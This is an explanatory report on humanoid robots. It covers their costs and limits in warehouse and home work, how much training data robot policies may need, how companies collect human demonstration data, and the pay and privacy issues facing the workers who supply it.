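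The best-known job of this kind belongs to Digit, Agility's humanoid, at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Digit lifts plastic bins weighing 2–4 kg off wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor belt. It moved 66 bins an hour at a conference demonstration, and Knuhtsen and colleagues think it is probably faster in the warehouse. It works two hours for each hour of charging. The job doesn't need speed, because a person doing it would spend much of the time waiting for the other machines. A dropped bin is also easy to pick up again.

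Companies using G1s for similar work told Knuhtsen and colleagues that the robots match Digit's pace. But a G1 has to stop and cool down for 5–10 minutes after 10–15 minutes of work, according to the study, so it works 50–67% of the time. On the ChinaTalk podcast later that month, Knuhtsen said a G1 works for five minutes and then rests for ten, or at best works for ten and rests for ten to fifteen, which lowers the share to 33–50%.

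The difference matters for cost. Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate that a fully teleoperated G1 can do this job for less than the $30 an hour that a worker costs. A rough version of the calculation uses their price of $27,300, a two-year life and a service contract at 15% of the price per year. With two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, the machine costs about $4.30 per scheduled hour. Suppose the remote operator costs another $10. An hour of actual work then costs:

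- $21 if the robot works 67% of the time
- $29 if it works 50% of the time
- $43 if it works 33% of the time

If an operator could steer a second robot while the first one cools, the last figure would fall to about $28, including the cost of the second robot.

Whether the robot is cheaper than the worker depends on the operator's wage. At $30 an hour, the robot would never be cheaper, however many hours it ran. Full teleoperation moves a job to a place with lower wages, but a person still does it. The definition of robot work used here excludes steered machines, so most of those 250 robots don't count as having done any.

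Factories have bought more robots than this, though mostly without published results. Counterpoint reports groups of AgiBot's G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. UBTECH raised its 2026 sales target for its factory model, the Walker S, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. These numbers show that manufacturers are interested, but to compare a robot with a worker, a buyer would also need to know how many parts it handles in an hour and how often someone has to help it.

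### A cleaning robot at home

Homes are harder for robots than warehouses because every home is different and people don't rearrange their homes to suit a robot. Chan describes a cleaning service in Beijing that sends a human cleaner and a robot with mechanical arms and hands. The robot arranges shoes, folds clothes and changes bin bags. Yang Ning, who tried the service, was amazed to see the robot sort the shoes at her door but found it inefficient and too big for a small house.

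Chan doesn't say how much of the robot's work is teleoperated. Either way, the service still needs a cleaner for each visit, so the robot adds to the labour cost unless it makes the cleaner much faster. Smart Analytics Global doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years.

### What keeps robots from doing more

**Heat.** The G1 overheats because of how its joints work. A gearbox with ratio $n$ multiplies the motor's turning force by $n$, so to produce a turning force $\tau$ at the joint, the motor has to supply only $\tau/n$. The current $I$ rises in proportion to the force the motor supplies, and the heat in its windings, which have resistance $R$, rises with the square of the current:

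$$\text{heat} = I^2 R \propto \left(\frac{\tau}{n}\right)^2 R$$

A motor with a 10:1 gearbox gives off 100 times as much heat as the same motor with a 100:1 gearbox holding the same load. Unitree uses low ratios, generally under 20:1, because those gearboxes are much cheaper and easier to make, and compensates with bigger motors. Unitree's original G1 could carry 2–3 kg with bent arms for two or three minutes, then needed at least half an hour to recover. By mid-2026, the G1 could carry 5 kg for 10–15 minutes, or for about a minute with its arms stretched out.

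Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had begun producing Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors the same day that the robot's AI, mechanical reliability and working life still needed work. He expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Tesla's managers said the hand was the hardest part of the hardware because of its custom gears, its structure and the need for it to last. Because Musk has strong reasons to promote Optimus, this account of its problems is more believable than most.

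Some jobs don't need a human-like hand. Niko Ciminelli, a SemiAnalysis author, argued on ChinaTalk that a robot could plug in data-centre cables with a specially made gripper and a model trained for that task. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for humanoids, which depends on their ability to do many different jobs.

Digit's two-to-one schedule of work to charging means a site needs three robots to keep two working. Swapping batteries would help, but a person or another machine would have to do it.

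**Safety near people.** A fixed arm can halt when someone presses its emergency stop, but a walking robot that did the same could fall on the person who pressed the button. Keeping people away solves this in a warehouse but not in a shop or a home. Counterpoint expects service uses to expand once makers have a complete safety strategy. Knuhtsen and colleagues say Agility is ahead of Unitree on safety.

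**Reliability.** Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and failures are independent, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. For 100 steps at 99% each:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

So a robot that almost never fails at any one step still fails at the whole task nearly two times out of three. To complete the whole task 90% of the time, it must succeed at each step 99.9% of the time, and to reach 95%, about 99.95%.

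This calculation underestimates the success rate of a robot that can notice its mistakes. If the robot detects every failure and can retry once, both attempts at a step fail only once in 10,000 times, and the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. If it detects only 80% of its failures, the task succeeds about 81% of the time. Noticing and recovering from errors can therefore help as much as avoiding them, provided that the error is reversible, like dropping a towel rather than a glass.

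Moving bins is a good first job for humanoid robots because each bin is a separate short task, so a failure on one doesn't affect the others. Even so, a robot that moves 66 bins an hour with 99% success would fail about once every 90 minutes. With 30 robots working, somebody would have to deal with a failure every three minutes.

### Can shows and research pay for better robots?

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that early robots don't need to be very useful, and cite the Chinese drone maker DJI as a precedent. Its first Phantom drone, released in January 2013 for $679, had no camera and flew for ten minutes. Hobbyists bought it anyway, because building a drone cost about twice as much and a professional one cost some $20,000. DJI's revenue rose from $4 million in 2011 to $130 million in 2013, and the company spent the money on better drones. By 2014 it sold one with a stabilised camera, which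 estate agents and wedding photographers could use, and by 2016 its drones were good enough for surveying and inspection.

Unitree has followed the same path so far. Sales to laboratories and hobbyists paid for the improvements that let the G1 carry a box for 15 minutes instead of three. Unitree plans to spend about 85% of the 4.2 billion yuan from its share sale on AI models and robot bodies, according to CnTechPost. Its research customers develop new robot software themselves, so they may help Unitree more directly than hobbyists helped DJI.

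But the Phantom's owner supplied the skill by flying the drone and choosing what to film, so DJI mainly had to make it steadier, cheaper and longer-lasting. An employer who buys a humanoid wants the robot to supply the skill, which cheaper motors don't provide. The drone precedent is good evidence that sales for shows and research can fund better joints and batteries, but weaker evidence that they can fund a robot that works unsupervised.

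The argument also depends on how long the early customers keep buying. Ciminelli himself said it was unclear whether today's models would create a consumer market. A theme park may not replace its robots once visitors are used to them, and a laboratory needs only a limited number. If rental demand falls before robots can do enough paid work to replace it, makers will have less money to improve the robots.

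## How much training data do robots need?

Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot would need. The two best-known estimates, 70,000 and 100,000 years of recordings, come from a loose comparison with language models. The largest training set described below holds about a million hours, or 114 years. Experiments that vary the amount of data are a better guide than either estimate, and they suggest that the amount needed depends mostly on how reliable the robot has to be.

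### Why robots can't learn from the internet as language models did

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, so any text can serve as training data without anyone labeling it. People had already put trillions of words online, and developers only had to collect them. Most roboticists expect robots to need a similar internet-scale record of everyday tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

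Robots need action data, such as joint positions, forces and motor commands, and almost none of it is online. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. But recovering exact finger positions from two-dimensional video remains unsolved, and Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doesn't expect a solution soon. Companies that train on video of people use software to estimate the hand positions and accept the errors.

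Recordings from different robots are also hard to pool. The joint commands that lift a cup with one arm won't work on an arm with different joints, whereas a sentence means the same thing whichever website it came from. *GR00T N1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on a policy for humanoids, uses the term "data islands" for these collections from incompatible robots, which include far too little data for any single humanoid.

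### Two estimates of the gap

The figure of 70,000 years comes from a blog post by the roboticist Chris Paxton, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* He starts from the 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that Meta used to train its language model Llama 2. He then assumes that a robot records ten camera frames a second, each worth one useful token:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}{10\ \text{tokens per second}} = 2 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds} \approx 6{,}338\ \text{years}$$

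(The post gives 6,377, apparently by mistake.) No robot records useful data every second of the day, so Paxton multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000.

Paxton thinks the goal may still be within reach. If 1,000 robots share the work, and simulated data and human video each cut the requirement by a factor of ten, the 70,000 years fall to 0.7. He thinks the fleet alone would probably be a billion-dollar project. The calculation also assumes that simulation, video and robots each teach something different, which he admits may be false.

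Goldberg's 100,000 years is the time a person would need to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperation recordings he knew of held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that pace, collecting as much robot data would take 100,000 years. But three months later, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the start-up was collecting over 10,000 hours of data a week, or more than a year's worth.

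Goldberg uses the gap to argue that companies should combine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots can start working and collect data on the job. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells package-sorting robots of this kind, so he has a stake in the argument.

Both estimates treat a second of robot experience as worth a few words of text. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) makes a similar comparison, using a reading speed of 300 words a minute, or about 6.5 tokens a second, and gets 20,000 years. At that speed, Goldberg's 100,000 years would equal about 20 trillion tokens, ten times Paxton's starting figure. The three results aren't independent evidence, because they rest on the same assumption applied to different amounts of text.

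None of the three shows how much useful information a second of robot data contains. Paxton counted each frame as one token because robot frames tend to repeat the same information, though he notes that an image really takes hundreds of tokens. If 100 of those tokens were useful, his estimate would fall from 6,338 years to 63, or about 556,000 hours, which is roughly how much data Generalist now has. If only one frame in ten showed anything new, the estimate would rise to 63,000 years, before the allowance for idle time.

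The target of 2 trillion tokens is just as arbitrary, because it is the amount of data used to train Llama 2, a language model. A 20-year-old can clear a table after about 117,000 waking hours. Evolution has prepared human brains for such tasks, but most robot policies also have a head start from earlier training on images and text.

### Datasets in hours

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes ABC-130K, the largest open set of teleoperation recordings. The set holds 3,553 hours of people steering two-armed robots through 195 tasks. According to Paxton, Physical Intelligence took a year to collect about 10,000 hours for $\pi_0$.

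Most of the larger datasets come from people instead of robots. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) released 50,000 hours of first-person video with estimated hand movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes over 100,000 hours that people recorded with handheld grippers. Generalist gets its recordings from devices that people wear. Dyna Robotics, another start-up, trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video and believes it can reach 10 million.

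The last two columns of the table show how many times larger each dataset would have to be to match Paxton's estimates, first without his allowance for idle time (56 million hours) and then with it (613 million).

| Dataset | Hours | Recorded from | Multiple needed, no idle time | Multiple needed, with idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | 3,553 | steered robots | 15,600 | 173,000 |
| $\pi_0$ | about 10,000 | robots | 5,600 | 61,000 |
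| Open-HumanWAM-50K | 50,000 | people on video | 1,100 | 12,000 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 | people with handheld grippers | 560 | 6,100 |
| Ambi Robotics | about 193,000 | package-sorting robots | 290 | 3,200 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | people with wearable devices | 206 | 2,300 |
| GEN-1 | over 500,000 | people with wearable devices | 111 | 1,200 |
| DYNA-2 | over 1,000,000 | people on video | 56 | 610 |

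On Paxton's own assumptions, GEN-0's dataset is about 206 times too small. Including idle time raises the multiple to 2,300, but that comparison is less fair because a dataset's hours already leave out most of the time when nobody was recording.

Many hours of data can cover only one kind of task. Ambi's robots recorded 22 years of data in four years at work, more than any other robots in the table, but all of it shows them handling packages. That data is unlikely to teach a robot to fold laundry.

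### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to the amount of data it trained on. Generalist uses this one:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{a}$$

$L$ is the error, $D$ is the amount of data, $D_c$ is a constant that sets the scale, and the exponent $a$ determines how quickly more data helps. Ten times the data multiplies the error by $10^{-a}$, whatever the value of $D_c$. If $a = 0.2$, that is

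$$10^{-0.2} \approx 0.63$$

so the error falls by 37%. The next tenfold increase removes 37% of what is left. Halving the error takes $2^{1/0.2} = 32$ times the data.

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) searched 327 papers for experiments of this kind and fitted a similar formula to the failure rates. The median exponent was 0.217, which means that halving the failures takes about 24 times the data. The average exponent was 0.389 for tasks like those in the training data, where halving the failures takes about 6 times the data, and 0.155 for unfamiliar tasks, where it takes nearly 90 times. These exponents are rough, because a typical experiment covered only a tenfold range of data with a handful of measurements.

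### What Generalist and Xiaomi measured

For GEN-0, Generalist trained models on different portions of its 270,000 hours, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. It measured next-action prediction error, the difference between a model's predicted movement and the actual movement in a recording it hasn't seen. Models trained on more data had lower error on all 16 sets. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

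Generalist also tested real robots in blind comparisons, and more pretraining data raised their success rates. The best reached 99% on some tasks, but only after training on more than 550 hours of recordings for those tasks. Generalist didn't state the exponent, so outsiders can't easily calculate how much data would be needed to reach a given error.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, trained on more than half a million hours of data. Generalist reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model with no pretraining. Those averages match the results for servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, each of which required only about an hour of robot data. GEN-1 succeeded less than 99% of the time on some other tasks that Generalist tried.

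The extra data probably explains little of this improvement. The dataset less than doubled, while the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. Data alone could do that only if the exponent were nearly 6, more than 20 times the typical value. Generalist also credits better training methods, including reinforcement learning. It says its latest model, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration.

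Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of data but used only 20,000 of them in its scaling tests because computing power was limited. It trained a 5-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of those 20,000 hours, and also trained 2- and 10-billion-parameter models on all of them. Action error on unseen recordings fell with more data and, to a lesser extent, with larger models.

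Xiaomi then gave all the models the same further training and tested them on real robots. The four tasks, which included putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, were familiar, but the rooms and objects were new. The 5-billion-parameter model succeeded 26% of the time without pretraining on movements, 53% with 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. The largest model reached 79%.

These results allow a rough calculation of what reliability would cost in data. The failure rate fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew eightfold, so

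$$a = \frac{\ln(47/25)}{\ln 8} \approx 0.30$$

If the same curve continued beyond 20,000 hours, the 5-billion-parameter model would need about:

- 410,000 hours for 90% success
- 4 million hours for 95%
- 800 million hours for 99%

Generalist already has more data than the first figure requires. The last figure happens to be close to Goldberg's 100,000 years, but it is only an illustration because it extends the curve 40,000-fold past the last measurement. It is more important that, on this curve, going from 90% to 99% takes about 2,000 times the data. GEN-1 reached 99% differently, by using recordings of each task and better training methods, and other companies will probably have to do the same.

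### Does a lower prediction error mean a better robot?

Prediction error is an imperfect measure of ability. If the person in a recording reached around a bottle from the left, a policy that reaches from the right gets a poor score, even though it would pick up the bottle. A policy with small errors can also fail if those errors compound.

Allshire and colleagues compared several measures with how well real robots threw bottles into a bin, loaded a dish rack and turned mugs the right way up. Validation loss, the quantity that training minimises, computed on unseen recordings, didn't track success. For one model it rose while the robot was getting better. The distance between predicted and recorded movements tracked success better than any other measure they tried. This supports the approach of Generalist and Xiaomi, which both measured errors in predicted movements. However, Allshire and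 colleagues warn that such measures can't reliably predict success rates or reveal how a robot will fail.

*EgoScale* (2026) also supports using prediction error. As human data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the error fell by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase, and this error strongly predicted how well real robots performed.

Average error can fall even when the errors that matter most do not. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) increased the human data a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours, while keeping the robot data fixed. Errors in wrist position fell by 10–20%, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position showed no consistent improvement. The success rate in a simulated kitchen rose by only five or six percentage points, which could be chance with 240 trials per model. The error results are a bad sign for humanoids with fingers, because they suggest that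 more video of people teaches a robot where to put its hand but not how to turn it or place its fingers.

Averages can also hide sudden gains. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a newsletter article about DYNA-2, reports that the average score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53% as the training video increased from 1,000 hours to a million. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the model scored zero with up to 100,000 hours and 90% with a million. Dyna designed and scored these tests itself and hasn't released the model. If the result holds up, steady gains in the average are little help in predicting when a robot will learn a particular job.

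### Hours or variety?

Generalist found that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. But the effect was fairly small in its published comparison of eight pretraining datasets, where the best and worst differed by less than 5% in prediction error. With a scaling exponent of 0.2, about 25% more data would reduce error by a similar amount.

Ma and colleagues found a larger effect in simulation. They built two 100-hour datasets, one covering 62 tasks in 222 scenes and the other 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes, then enlarged both in stages to the same 5,000 hours. Because both series end with the same data, the difference between their fitted slopes measures the benefit of the extra variety at 100 hours, which was roughly 8 percentage points of success against unfamiliar backgrounds.

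But *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) found that more variety can also hurt. With a fixed set of 500 tasks, increasing the data from 1,000 to 4,000 hours raised the model's generalization score from 5.0 to 7.8. With 6,000 tasks and 12,000 hours, the score was only 7.0, and precision got worse. The results probably differ because Ma and colleagues added new scenes as well as tasks and tested the robot in new scenes, whereas Sun and colleagues added increasingly rare tasks. Variety seems to help most when it resembles what the robot will encounter.

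Sun and colleagues used RoboDojo, a demanding simulated benchmark with over 42 tasks. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* set a record on it in July 2026 with a 14% success rate, which shows how far robots still have to go.

For now, the clearest benefit of a large dataset is that the robot needs fewer examples of each new task. In Ma and colleagues' tests against unfamiliar backgrounds, a model with 5,000 hours of pretraining and five demonstrations per task beat one without that pretraining that had 50 demonstrations. Sun and colleagues found the same benefit when a real robot folded cloth. Twenty robot demonstrations weren't enough, even with 500 more by people. With the same demonstrations, the robot succeeded 80% of the time once the model had also trained on a broad mix of human tasks and about 90 hours of other robot data.

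## Can people supply the data, by steering robots or by being filmed?

People can probably supply enough hours of data. Workers with cameras on their heads already record millions of hours, and robots do better after training on the footage. But video doesn't capture the force and touch data a robot needs, and the best published results also required some recordings from robots.

Companies collect human data in three main ways. People steer robots (teleoperation), work with a copy of the robot's hand, or wear a camera while they work. The last method produces egocentric video, which is filmed from the worker's point of view.

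### Steering a robot

As a person steers the robot, a computer saves the camera images, joint positions and commands. After each attempt, someone resets the scene, marks the attempt as good or bad, and describes the task in words. Developers can train on these recordings directly because they already show the robot's own body and movements. The main thing missing is touch, since most operators work by sight and can't feel what the robot is holding. This is one reason their demonstrations are slow.

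Teleoperation is expensive because every operator needs a robot. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* (Jaimin, 2026) puts the price of a workstation at $40,000–60,000 and its output at about three hours of demonstrations a day. If the station runs every day for two years, the equipment alone costs $18–27 per recorded hour. Sensei, a start-up that sells an alternative, says on its Y Combinator page that robotics companies employ teams of 5 to 20 operators, mostly in labs and offices, where varied and realistic demonstrations are hard to record.

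In China, an hour of teleoperated data sells for about 500–1,000 yuan ($74–148), according to 易's *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026). A data collector there can earn 120 yuan ($18) a day, according to 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*. Even if a day yields only three hours of usable data, wages come to 40 yuan per hour of data, less than a tenth of the selling price.

### Working with a copy of the robot's hand

A cheaper method is to have a person do the task with a hand-held gripper that has the same shape as the robot's. Researchers at Stanford and Columbia developed the best-known version, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which has a GoPro camera attached. The person uses it to pick up a cup, for example, and software works out from the video how the gripper moved and when it closed. Because the two grippers match, the video looks much like what the robot would see.

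This works well for two-fingered grippers but not for multi-fingered hands, which have 20 or more joints. For those, the same researchers built DexUMI, an exoskeleton worn like an oversized glove. Sensors measure the angle of each joint directly, and software replaces the person's hand with the robot's in the video. Jaimin reports an 86% success rate across two robot hands.

The equipment costs far less than a robot. Jaimin puts the parts for AirExo-2, another exoskeleton, at about $600. Sunday, a start-up developing a home robot called Memo, uses a $400 kit with a camera and a glove that matches Memo's three-fingered hand. Sacra's *Sunday Trains Memo Without Teleoperation* reports that the company has more than 1,000 gloves in over 500 households and claims it can convert the recordings into robot movements with about 90% fidelity.

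Wearable devices don't record whether a robot's arm could make the wearer's movements. A person can reach around a tap in a way that would bend a robot's elbow past its limit. Most also don't measure force. Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* calls touch one of the biggest gaps in human data, though some suppliers have begun to record it.

### Filming people at work

For egocentric video, the worker only has to wear a camera. The conversion into training data happens afterwards:

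1. Software tracks how the camera moved, so that it can separate movements of the hands from movements of the head.
2. It estimates the position of 21 points on each hand in every frame.
3. Filters remove footage in which the hands are out of view, the estimates jump about or nothing happens.
4. People or AI models describe each action in words.
5. More software converts the hand movements into robot movements.

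A headset can make the estimates more accurate. *EgoDex* (2025), a dataset recorded with Apple's Vision Pro, contains 829 hours of video with the tracked positions of the head, arms, wrists and every finger joint. Footage from an ordinary camera depends more on software, and much of it is unusable. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours from five datasets and kept 50,000 after filtering and selection.

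Video doesn't record touch, which may matter more. 易 describes a garment worker who feels whether the cloth is lined up and adjusts her pressure. The video shows her hands moving but not how hard they press. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), an employee of Objectways, an Indian data company, says a grip that is safe for the steel plates common in India could smash an American ceramic one. Objectways therefore also pays Americans to film their housework, but this footage still doesn't show a robot how hard to grip the plates.

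Fingers also disappear behind the objects they hold. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that customers of Memories.ai, a start-up that sells first-person video, ask for wrist cameras to show exactly when a hand touches something.

| | Teleoperation | Hand-held gripper, glove or exoskeleton | Egocentric video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | robot's camera views, joint positions and commands | video, plus the gripper's path or finger-joint angles | video, plus estimated hand positions |
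| Loses | operator's sense of touch, natural speed | limits of the robot's arm, usually force | force, touch, hidden fingers, exact joint motion |
| Equipment | $40,000–60,000 | about $400–600 | a phone, camera or headset |
| Price per hour in China | $74–148 | $15–44 | $15–44 |
| Output | about 3 hours per robot per day | depends on the wearer's time | up to a full shift, before filtering |

The prices are 易's. They put wearable devices and video in one category, and detailed processing can cost extra.

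### Converting a human hand into a robot hand

The conversion of human movements into robot movements is called retargeting. For a two-fingered gripper, it can be as simple as measuring the gap $d$ between the thumb and index finger. Ma and colleagues turn this into a number from 0 (closed) to 1 (open):

$$g = \frac{d - d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}} - d_{\text{closed}}}$$

Suppose a person's gap ranges from 1 cm to 11 cm, and they hold a cup 6 cm wide. Then $g = 0.5$. A robot gripper that opens to 8 cm would close to half of that, 4 cm, and squeeze the cup. Later training on the robot can correct this. For robots that must work without such training, Ma and colleagues use the gap itself, so the gripper's target is also 6 cm.

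Fingers are harder because copying a person's joint angles puts the robot's fingertips in the wrong place. Take a finger with two equal segments of length $\ell$ and one joint, bent by an angle $\theta$. The distance from knuckle to fingertip is

$$r = 2\ell\cos(\theta/2)$$

If a person's finger has two 4 cm segments and the joint between them bends 60°, the fingertip is 6.9 cm from the knuckle. A robot finger with 5 cm segments and the same bend would reach 8.7 cm and miss the object. It has to bend 92° to put its fingertip at the right distance. If its joint stops at 90°, the fingertip can get no closer than 7.1 cm, which is about a millimetre and a half too far.

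Software does the same for the whole hand by searching for the joint angles that best match the person's pose within the robot's limits. *EgoScale*, an experiment led by Nvidia, used this method to convert 21 points on a human hand into angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. When trained on wrist movements alone, the robot performed poorly, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. Training on fingertip positions worked better but inconsistently, because small errors could produce impossible hand poses.

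Much of the video's usefulness comes from the estimated hand movements. Ma and colleagues trained two models on the same 1,000 hours of video, one on the video alone and one with hand movements included for half of it. In a simulation with unfamiliar backgrounds, the model trained without movements succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained with them.

### EgoScale: 20,854 hours of video

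EgoScale tested whether video of people could teach a robot to use hands with fingers. The training had three stages. The first used 20,854 hours of first-person video, recorded in places such as homes, flower shops and furniture workshops. The second used recordings of people (about 50 hours) and a teleoperated robot (four hours) doing the same 344 tabletop tasks, with the cameras in matching positions. The third used 100 robot demonstrations of each test task, except rolling up a shirt, which had 20.

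The robot was a Galaxea R1 Pro, a humanoid on wheels. Its five tasks were to roll a shirt, separate a card from a deck and sort it, move fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap, and transfer liquid with a syringe. Compared with the third stage alone, the full training raised the average success rate by 54%. The paper doesn't say whether that increase is relative or in percentage points.

To measure the effect of the amount of video, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and skipped the second stage. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The steady fall in prediction error lies almost exactly on this line:

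$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D$$

EgoScale defines $D$ as hours of video, but that can't be right, because the error would be negative above about 3,000 hours. If $D$ is in thousands of hours, the formula gives 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, which is plausible. The line would then reach zero at roughly 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before that. Several companies plan to collect more video than this, and EgoScale doesn't show how much the extra hours will help.

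The four hours of robot data were important. In a separate test, the robot was trained on 100 human demonstrations of a new task and one robot demonstration, or one per bottle in the bottle task. With all the earlier training, it folded a shirt 88% of the time and unscrewed bottles 55% of the time. Without either the large video dataset or the matched recordings, it failed.

The training also improved the performance of a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks. But *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that the main results came from a hand very similar to a human one. It is unclear how well the method would work for hands with a very different shape.

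More video also helped in later experiments. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased the human video in four steps from zero to 7,831 hours while keeping the robot data and the amount of training fixed. Success on four real-robot tasks rose at every step. Nvidia used over 20,000 hours of human video for GR00T N1.7, released in April (NVIDIA, 2026), and over 400,000 hours for GR00T 2 in November. 易 reports that adding all the video raised GR00T 2's average progress on 72 tasks from 50% to 70%, which is a useful gain but a small one for so much video.

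### Open-HumanWAM: 50,000 hours of video

Ma and colleagues trained a world action model (a policy that also predicts video) on 50,000 hours of human video and no robot data. They then gave it 50 robot demonstrations per task. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks, the final version succeeded 92% of the time in familiar scenes and 69% when the backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height varied.

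Human video helped almost only in unfamiliar conditions. In familiar scenes, an earlier version succeeded about 88% of the time with or without human video. The table shows that version's results in unfamiliar conditions.

| Human video | New backgrounds | All conditions varied |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29% | 8% |
| 100 hours | 49% | 22% |
| 5,000 hours | 62% | 32% |
| 50,000 hours | 73% | 43% |

The first 100 hours added 20 percentage points with new backgrounds, and the next 49,900 added 24.

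On a real two-armed robot, the model stacked paper cups, folded towels, put things in a drawer and tidied a desk. It succeeded in 87.5% of trials, compared with 57.5% for the same model without human video. When the researchers changed the tablecloth or lighting, the model with human video still succeeded in 67.5% of trials, while the model without it succeeded in one trial out of 40. The percentages are rough because there were only ten trials per task in each condition, but chance can't explain a gap that large.

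The model scored lowest on RoboDojo, a benchmark on which the best robots still mostly fail. It averaged 14.2%, and only 1.5% on tasks with unfamiliar instructions. Ma and colleagues partly blame the model's simple design, which has no special components for memory or reasoning. That can't easily explain why success on the benchmark's generalization tasks fell from 22% to under 2% when the scenes were randomized. Training on 50,000 hours of human video didn't solve this problem, but it isn't specific to human video, since none of the other models they compared did better than 6% on the randomized scenes.

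A second model combined human video with 14,618 hours of robot data. It attempted 20 real tasks without any demonstrations of them, guided by a picture of the desired result. Trained on robot data alone, it succeeded 20% of the time, and adding about 46,000 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%. The robot never plugged in a cable or put an object in a closed drawer. It also got worse at lifting a block, from 80% to 30%, though each figure comes from only ten tries. When half of every training batch came from robots, it lifted the block 90% of the time, and success on the ten hardest tasks rose from 19% to 27%. Too much human video can apparently interfere with what the model learns about the robot's body.

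Even so, an hour of human video can help more than an hour of robot data in early training. Ma and colleagues compared equal amounts of each and found that human video gave better results from 500 hours upwards. A thousand hours of human video also beat 5,000 hours of robot recordings. At Chinese prices, the video would cost $15,000–44,000 and the robot recordings $370,000–740,000. This helps explain why so many companies are now buying cameras, although the tests were in simulation, with simple grippers, and both models then trained on robot demonstrations of the test tasks.

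### Who collects the data

In May 2026, the start-up Shift offered to clean any New York City apartment for free. Understanding AI reports that Shift's cleaners wore baseball caps with cameras under the brims, and that the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. The offer was for a limited time and may have been partly a publicity stunt.

Larger projects are under way in China. The online retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each, according to 易. Mifeng (觅蜂科技), a company that grew out of AgiBot, had produced 20,000 recording devices and more than a million hours of data by August. China also has teleoperation centres, where a reporter for Understanding AI watched men in virtual-reality headsets steer humanoids to open fridges, sweep up rubbish and move pillows.

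In the United States, Figure has an agreement with the property company Brookfield that gives it access to more than 100,000 homes, as well as offices and warehouses, according to Jaimin. Figure may not have filmed in all of them. In September 2025, Figure showed a robot that could follow commands such as "go to the fridge" after training only on human video. Walking to a fridge requires no finger movements, so this is limited evidence that robots can learn household chores the same way.

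Figure also pays the public to film themselves through an app called Index. Figure says that by October 2026, people in 112 countries had downloaded the app 1.26 million times and uploaded 37.5 million clips. Memories.ai told Shao that its contributors recorded over a million hours in a month, and it aims to have more than 10 million hours by March 2027. It has raised $16 million in total, so unless customers paid in advance, it must have spent less than $16 on each hour recorded that month.

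### Pay and privacy

Contributors often earn less than the advertised rate. Mifeng's staff told reporters that its app would pay 45 yuan ($6.70) an hour. 易 tried it and found that the basic rate was 20 yuan, with the rest depending on a daily bonus. 易 spent half an hour on chores such as wiping a table, but the app accepted just over 20 minutes of the video and paid less than 10 yuan. Renting the camera costs 19–39 yuan a day, so at the basic rate, the first hour or two of accepted video each day only covers the rental.

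Factory workers may not have a choice about being filmed. 易 describes a garment worker who gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera. In the Indian city of Karur, NPR met Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons for $90 a month, or about 40 cents an hour. She was wearing a camera for the third time, and nobody had told her that the video would train robots. Astha Kapoor, who studies technology's effects on people at the Aapti Institute, called the practice "exploitation of labor."

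Data collectors at Objectways have to start again if they get the timing or order of steps wrong, and they report that many of their videos get deleted, according to a Particle News summary of an LA Times investigation.

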